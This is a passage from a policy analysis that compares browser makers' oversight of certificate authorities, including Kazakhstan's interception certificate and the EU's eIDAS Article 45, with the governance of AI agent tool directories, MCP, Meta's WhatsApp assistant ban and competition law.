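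Browser makers tend to punish faults that outsiders can verify, partly because they have to justify their decisions in public. Anyone can confirm that a certificate authority replied late, but hardly anyone outside it can tell whether it guards its keys well. When Google dropped Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, it gave reasons, quoted by The Stack, that anyone could check on Bugzilla. None involved a forged certificate or a stolen key. Software strengthens this bias because it can test the format of millions of certificates overnight.

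Success is also easiest to measure on things that are easy to check. The sharp fall in faulty certificates by 2017, for instance, was only in certificates that broke the published standards. That is a real improvement, but a certificate obtained by fraud can meet all of those standards.

A browser maker can learn about a certificate authority's work from small faults in its paperwork, because most of that work is following procedures carefully. An authority that takes seven months to answer a question in quiet times will probably not do better during a break-in, and DigiNotar's silence gave an attacker weeks to read people's mail. In Google's case, the complaint about lateness revealed that too few people were responsible for replying, which was a more serious weakness.

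Passing a gatekeeper's checks is a much poorer guide to whether an agent tool is trustworthy, because a dishonest developer can have a verified identity, correct labels and a well-written privacy policy. MCP's specification requires that users "explicitly consent to and understand" what happens to their data, but a test can only confirm that a consent box appeared, not that anybody understood it. Bucknall and colleagues note that the designers of the official registry postponed source-code scanning and defences against malicious tool descriptions until later versions.

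This failure, too, has already appeared. Most of the catalogues that researchers tested accepted their test program, and none of the companies that run the main directories promises to detect what a server does with data after receiving it. Host makers can fairly reply that simple checks are better than none, and that they can run them on every tool every day, which would be impossible with a full security review. But it would be wrong to advertise simple checks as proof of safety, and Anthropic, to its credit, doesn't do this with its "Verified" label.

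The OSV database dates its entries on malicious packages, so anyone can see how long each package stays in the popular catalogues after its entry appears. If catalogues reject new tools within hours for missing labels but leave known malicious ones up for weeks, they are checking for the wrong things.

### Signs to watch for

| Failure | Cause | Already seen in agent protocols? | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
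| The gatekeeper judges its competitors | One company helps write the rules, picks the tools and sells its own | The conflict, yes; abuse of it, no | Tools vanish or lose their place soon after the host maker launches a similar one |
| A member is too big to remove | Too many people depend on it | No | A requirement becomes optional after a large host ignores it |
| Those who bear the cost have no vote | They are too many and too scattered to organise, and seats are expensive | Yes, in the July changes to MCP | Nearly all accepted proposals come from the platinum companies |
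| Gatekeepers drift apart | Each wants control over its own product | Private additions, yes; rival extensions and a serious fork, no | Functions found in only one host never reach the shared standard |
| Enforcement follows what is easy to check | Proof of a formal fault is cheap, and proof of harm is rare | Yes, in directories and catalogues | Known malicious tools stay listed while small formal faults get quick rejections |

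## How governments and competition law limit private gatekeepers

Browser makers decide which certificates the web accepts, though no government gave them that job, and some governments have tried to change or bypass their decisions. Kazakhstan told its citizens to trust a state certificate that browsers had refused, and browser makers blocked it. But when the European Union passed a law on which certificates browsers must recognise, browser makers had to adapt.

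### Kazakhstan's root certificate

In November 2015 Kazakhstan amended its communications law to require internet providers to use a "national security certificate" on traffic crossing the border, which would have let the state decrypt it. The government dropped the plan after several organisations sued. It had also asked Mozilla to add a state root certificate to Firefox's root store. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov et al., 2020) reports that Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and people feared that the state would use the certificate for interception.

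In July 2019, Kazakhstan's government had internet providers text customers, telling them to install a state root certificate on every phone and computer. A device with that root would accept a certificate from the state for any website. Equipment in the network could then pose as Facebook, read a user's messages and pass them on to the real site. Public certificate logs gave no protection, because browsers don't require log timestamps for certificates issued under roots that the device's owner has added.

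Sundara Raman and colleagues tested 6,736 servers in Kazakhstan. The government's system intercepted connections to 7 per cent of the servers when they tested from North America, and to 24 per cent when they tested from inside the country. Of the world's 10,000 most popular sites, 37 triggered interception, including 20 Google services and seven sites connected with Facebook. The government said its root certificate was for security, but the system mostly targeted social media and communication sites, which looks more like surveillance. Nobody was forced to install the certificate, but most of the targeted sites used a setting that stops users from clicking past a certificate warning, so people who refused couldn't open those sites.

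The government switched the system off on 7 August, after 21 days of intermittent use, and the president called it a test he had ordered. Two weeks later Google and Mozilla blocked the root in Chrome and Firefox, even on devices whose owners had installed it.

This went further than removing an authority from a root store, because the browser overrode its user's settings. Browsers normally accept roots that a device's owner adds, since developers and employers need them. Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) says this feature should not be used to intercept traffic on the public internet. Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* (2019) argues that users had no meaningful choice about installing the certificate. Both arguments are convincing, but Mozilla also relied on its own manifesto, which no Kazakh voter or court had approved.

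In December 2020, during a cyber-security exercise, Kazakhstan tried again to intercept encrypted traffic, using a new root certificate. An official said that about 70 per cent of traffic was now encrypted and that the state could not find prohibited content without inspecting it. Erwin and Wilson (2020) announced in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla would block the certificate.

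Some interception continued. *Kazakhstan*, a study by OONI, which measures internet censorship through volunteers' devices, found state certificates intercepting connections to at least 14 domains, including Pinterest, on at least 19 networks between 2021 and 2024. The certificates didn't work in Firefox because Mozilla had blocked the roots behind them. The study also found that internet providers had apparently blocked 17 news sites and 73 sites for censorship-evading software by cutting off connections as they began. Browser makers can't prevent this kind of blocking, even though they can prevent a government from secretly reading a page.

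### What Article 45 requires

The EU's eIDAS regulation covers electronic identification and services such as digital signatures. It provides for "qualified" website certificates, which name the person or company behind a site. A public body in an EU member state supervises the issuers of these certificates, whereas browser makers supervise ordinary certificate authorities.

In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise qualified certificates. The final text, adopted by the European Union in 2024, requires browser makers to support them and to display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt for their first five years in the browser business. Article 45 prohibits any mandatory requirements for qualified certificates beyond those in the regulation.

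Article 45a lets a browser maker take "precautionary measures" only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the loss of integrity of particular certificates. The browser maker must then explain its actions in writing to the Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's owner. The supervisor investigates, and if it decides not to withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

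Read literally, this would have made it hard to act against a qualified issuer with a record like Entrust's, which included broken promises but no break-in and no proof that a particular certificate was dangerous.

### The objections and the Commission's answer

By 8 November 2023, the day negotiators agreed on the text, more than 500 scientists and researchers from 39 countries had signed an open letter against the draft. They argued that a mistake or a deliberate act by one member state would affect citizens in all the others. Mozilla warned that any EU government could issue certificates for spying on people across the Union, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023). Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) objected that the article would make it harder for browsers to enforce security requirements.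 The Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the Web* (2023) said the law would transfer power over trust from browsers to governments, and called it "a solution in search of a problem". Milton Mueller, one of Grindal's co-authors, helped found that project.

Some of the law's supporters also had a commercial interest in it. European Signature Dialog represents companies that sell qualified certificates. Its *ESD Experts Support Trilogue Compromise and Emphasize Necessity for Highest Security* (2023) pointed out that Mozilla was the only browser maker to sign an industry statement against the text, and that Firefox had just 3 per cent of the market. According to the campaign site Last Chance for eIDAS (2023), the group also claimed that browsers would have to trust qualified certificates and would need permission from ETSI, a European standards body, before applying checks such as Certificate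 Transparency.

The Commission read the law differently. In a statement annexed to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), it said that browsers had to support qualified certificates for the "sole purpose" of displaying the owner's identity. Browsers could keep their own security policies and decide how to set up encrypted connections.

If that reading holds, most of the danger disappears. Suppose a corrupt issuer gives a spy a qualified certificate in the name of a Lisbon bank. The browser would still require an ordinary certificate from an authority in its root store before opening an encrypted connection, so the spy could not impersonate the bank's website with the qualified certificate alone. But the Commission's statement is not part of the law. If an issuer and a browser maker disagreed about the text, the EU's Court of Justice would have the final decision,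 and the issuer could cite the ban on additional requirements in its favour.

*EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) studied the arguments on both sides and found that many depended on how the EU would implement the law.

### How the EU has applied it

The Commission was supposed to name the technical standards for qualified certificates by May 2025, but did so nearly seven months late. While the Commission was still working on them, Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, asked that qualified issuers not be required to join browsers' root programs and that public logging wait until Europe had its own logs.

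The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) did not grant the exemption. Its preamble says that the standards leave browser makers free to secure connections and check domains with whatever technology they think best. The regulation also lets issuers bind a qualified certificate to an ordinary one, so the ordinary certificate protects the connection while the qualified one supplies the owner's name. The rules apply from 6 January 2027.

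Mozilla has already started to adapt Firefox. In mid-2026 one of its engineers turned on the display of qualified certificates by default in the desktop version being prepared as Firefox 153, but not on Android.

So far, the browser makers have kept most of what they wanted. They have to show some extra information, but they still choose whose certificates can secure a connection. The researchers' warnings were reasonable at the time, because the articles contain less about browsers' freedom than the Commission's later assurances do.

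### Should governments stay out?

Grindal and colleagues give several reasons for limiting the role of governments. The web is global, but national rules would differ. A treaty would take years and probably fail because rival powers would not agree. The companies that run the system also know more than governments do about what a rule will cost and what it will break.

Their strongest reason is that governments are sometimes the attackers. They cite the surveillance Edward Snowden revealed and some governments' use of certificates to spy on web traffic. They also repeat some industry experts' claim that Iranians attacked DigiNotar because browsers would not accept Iran's own certificate. There is little evidence for that motive, but Kazakhstan's campaign is enough to support their argument, because a government that could order its root into every browser would not have needed to text people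 to install it.

The case against leaving everything to companies is that users can't vote them out. Bucknall and colleagues observe that whoever writes a widely used protocol has great power over the people who depend on it, even without formal authority. DigiNotar's business ended without a hearing, and Google gave Chunghwa Telecom only general reasons for its removal. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla operate globally, but all four are based in the United States and subject to its laws.

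Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different powers. A government can require a browser maker to give written reasons, notify the people affected and allow an appeal without choosing certificate authorities itself. Article 45a contains much of this, but it wrongly lets the supervisor then press for acceptance of a certificate the browser maker considers unsafe. A supervisor's error may expose millions of people's messages, which is a greater harm than the business failure that may follow if a browser maker misjudges an authority.

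The case for outside control is stronger for agent tools, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete with some of the tools they admit. Competition authorities have begun to examine a similar conflict in a messaging app.

### Meta and rival assistants on WhatsApp

WhatsApp sells businesses a connection that lets their software exchange messages with customers. OpenAI, Microsoft and several start-ups used it to offer AI assistants inside the app. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp and has put its own assistant there, changed the terms to exclude companies whose main product is a general-purpose assistant. An airline, for example, could still use AI to answer questions about its flights. The ban took effect in January 2026 for companies already using the service.

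Meta said that the service was designed for businesses talking to customers, that chatbots strained it, and that people could reach rival assistants through app stores and websites. Critics replied that Meta was closing off an app with billions of users just as people were choosing an assistant.

Italy's competition authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 over how the company put Meta AI into WhatsApp. It added the new terms to the case in November, and in December ordered Meta to suspend them while it investigated. The European Commission opened a case that month covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that the terms appeared to break competition law and that it intended to order interim measures. The Commission had imposed such measures only once in the previous two decades, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. It evidently feared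 that a normal investigation would end too late to help the excluded companies.

In March 2026 Meta said it would let rival assistants use WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months, for a fee. Neither authority had yet made a final decision on whether Meta had broken the law. A high enough fee would keep small companies out as effectively as a ban.

The WhatsApp case is about whether a platform must admit an assistant, while Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is about whether the law forbids an assistant to use a platform without the operator's permission.

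### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act also imposes duties on large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, without requiring proof of abuse. For example, they must let smaller messaging services connect to their own. That duty doesn't settle the WhatsApp dispute, because an AI assistant offered through WhatsApp is not a rival messaging service.

In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do under the Act for competing AI companies. One part covered access to the Android features that Google's own assistant, Gemini, uses, and the other covered search data. The Commission gave itself six months to finish.

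The EU's Digital Markets Act could one day cover directories of agent tools. It applies to services such as app stores and virtual assistants, though the first designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistant. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU and its owner is large enough. ChatGPT probably has the users. It is less clear whether it has enough business users of the right kind, or whether its plugin catalogue legally counts as an app store. If the European Commission decided that it did, OpenAI would have to offer developers fair and non-discriminatory terms. Its present right to remove any plugin without notice would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

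Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, think that technology will do much to limit private gatekeepers. They call legal remedies "reactive and narrow", although they note that the Commission made Microsoft disclose its protocols in 2004. They think that once agents can use a website as a person does, its owner will have no reason to withhold a proper connection. They cite a test of everyday web tasks on which agents' success rate rose from about 9 per cent in March 2023 to 72 per cent in January 2026, compared with 78 per cent for people.

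That shows that agents can use the sites, but the owners may still refuse to let them. In September 2026, while still suing Perplexity, Amazon also began to block Muse, Meta's assistant. An assistant that runs inside WhatsApp is even more exposed, because Meta can close its account.

### When competitors exclude someone together

Competition law is much harder on companies that exclude someone together than on a company that does so alone. In the United States, a firm may generally choose whom it deals with, as the Supreme Court stated in the Colgate case in 1919. The exceptions apply to monopolists, and judges use them sparingly. Agreements among competitors come under a different part of the law, which can apply even if none of them is a monopolist.

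Courts have often applied this rule to standards bodies. In *Radiant Burners* (1961) a maker of gas heaters complained that the American Gas Association had unfairly refused its seal of approval, and that the association's member gas companies would not supply gas to heaters without the seal. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. In *Allied Tube* (1988) makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes, which were rejected by 394 votes to 390. The court held that the steel interests could be liable, even though they had followed the association's rules.

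The same dispute could arise over agent tools. Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to connect their products only to MCP servers with an AAIF certificate. A developer who failed the test could argue, as the heater company did, that competitors had designed it and then jointly cut off anyone who didn't pass. The companies would answer that the test protected users. Courts often accept such reasons if the criteria are objective and the procedure is fair, so the AAIF's lack of a conflict-of-interest policy would become a legal weakness as well as an ethical one.

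Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, a standard does not normally breach EU competition law if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access is on fair terms. MCP does well on access because its specification is free, and compliance with it is voluntary. It does less well on participation because few people make the final decisions. Compliance would also no longer be voluntary if companies jointly refused to connect to uncertified servers.

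This helps to explain why browser makers write common rules in the Forum but decide on distrust separately. Grindal and colleagues give a commercial reason, that each company wants to control the risks in its own product. Competition law is at least as good an explanation. If Google, Apple and Microsoft voted in the Forum to expel a certificate authority, the authority's competitors would be present, and Google itself issues certificates. The Forum's meetings traditionally begin with a warning about competition law.

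Separate decisions can have nearly the same effect as a joint one. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days of one another, and three of them dropped Entrust within a few months. Companies may copy a competitor as long as they don't agree to do so. Google's public announcements and Mozilla's open mailing list make it easier to show that each company reached its own decision.

Host makers could work the same way. The AAIF could publish a test and its results, and each host maker could decide for itself whether to warn users about a server, refuse it or do nothing. This would cause some confusion, as happened when Chrome and Firefox set different cut-off dates for Entrust.

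### Official standards for agents

Several public bodies are working on standards for agents. Bucknall and colleagues report that the American standards institute, NIST, has launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote trusted use of agents and secure "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". By June 2026 the initiative had supported a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, and a request for comments on agent security, neither of which is a standard yet.

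The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, has also begun work on standards for agents, as has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. ISO's committee on AI has produced more general standards that partly apply to agents.

None of this work binds companies by itself. ITU recommendations and ISO standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law. China has both mandatory and recommended national standards, and a research institute can't make a standard mandatory on its own. NIST can't make private companies follow its guidance, though American government agencies must follow some of its standards.

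*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes standards as "soft law", in contrast to legislation and regulation. It cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on or related to AI, and reports that companies are unsure which to follow. But a voluntary standard can acquire legal force. The documents the Commission listed for qualified website certificates came from ETSI, and from January they will be the standard for judging whether a certificate meets the regulation.

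Governments can also use their buying power. If American agencies bought only agents that met a NIST identity standard, suppliers would probably build that standard into the products they sell to everyone. Congress would not have to pass a law about agents first, because the agencies would be acting as customers.

Official backing doesn't guarantee that a standard will succeed. In the 1980s and early 1990s the United States and European governments required ISO's networking standards in some of their purchases, but they let the requirement fade once people had settled on the internet's protocols. People have now settled on MCP, so an official standard is more likely to succeed if it adds rules on identity and permission to MCP than if it tries to replace it. NIST may have concluded the same, since it has joined the AAIF.
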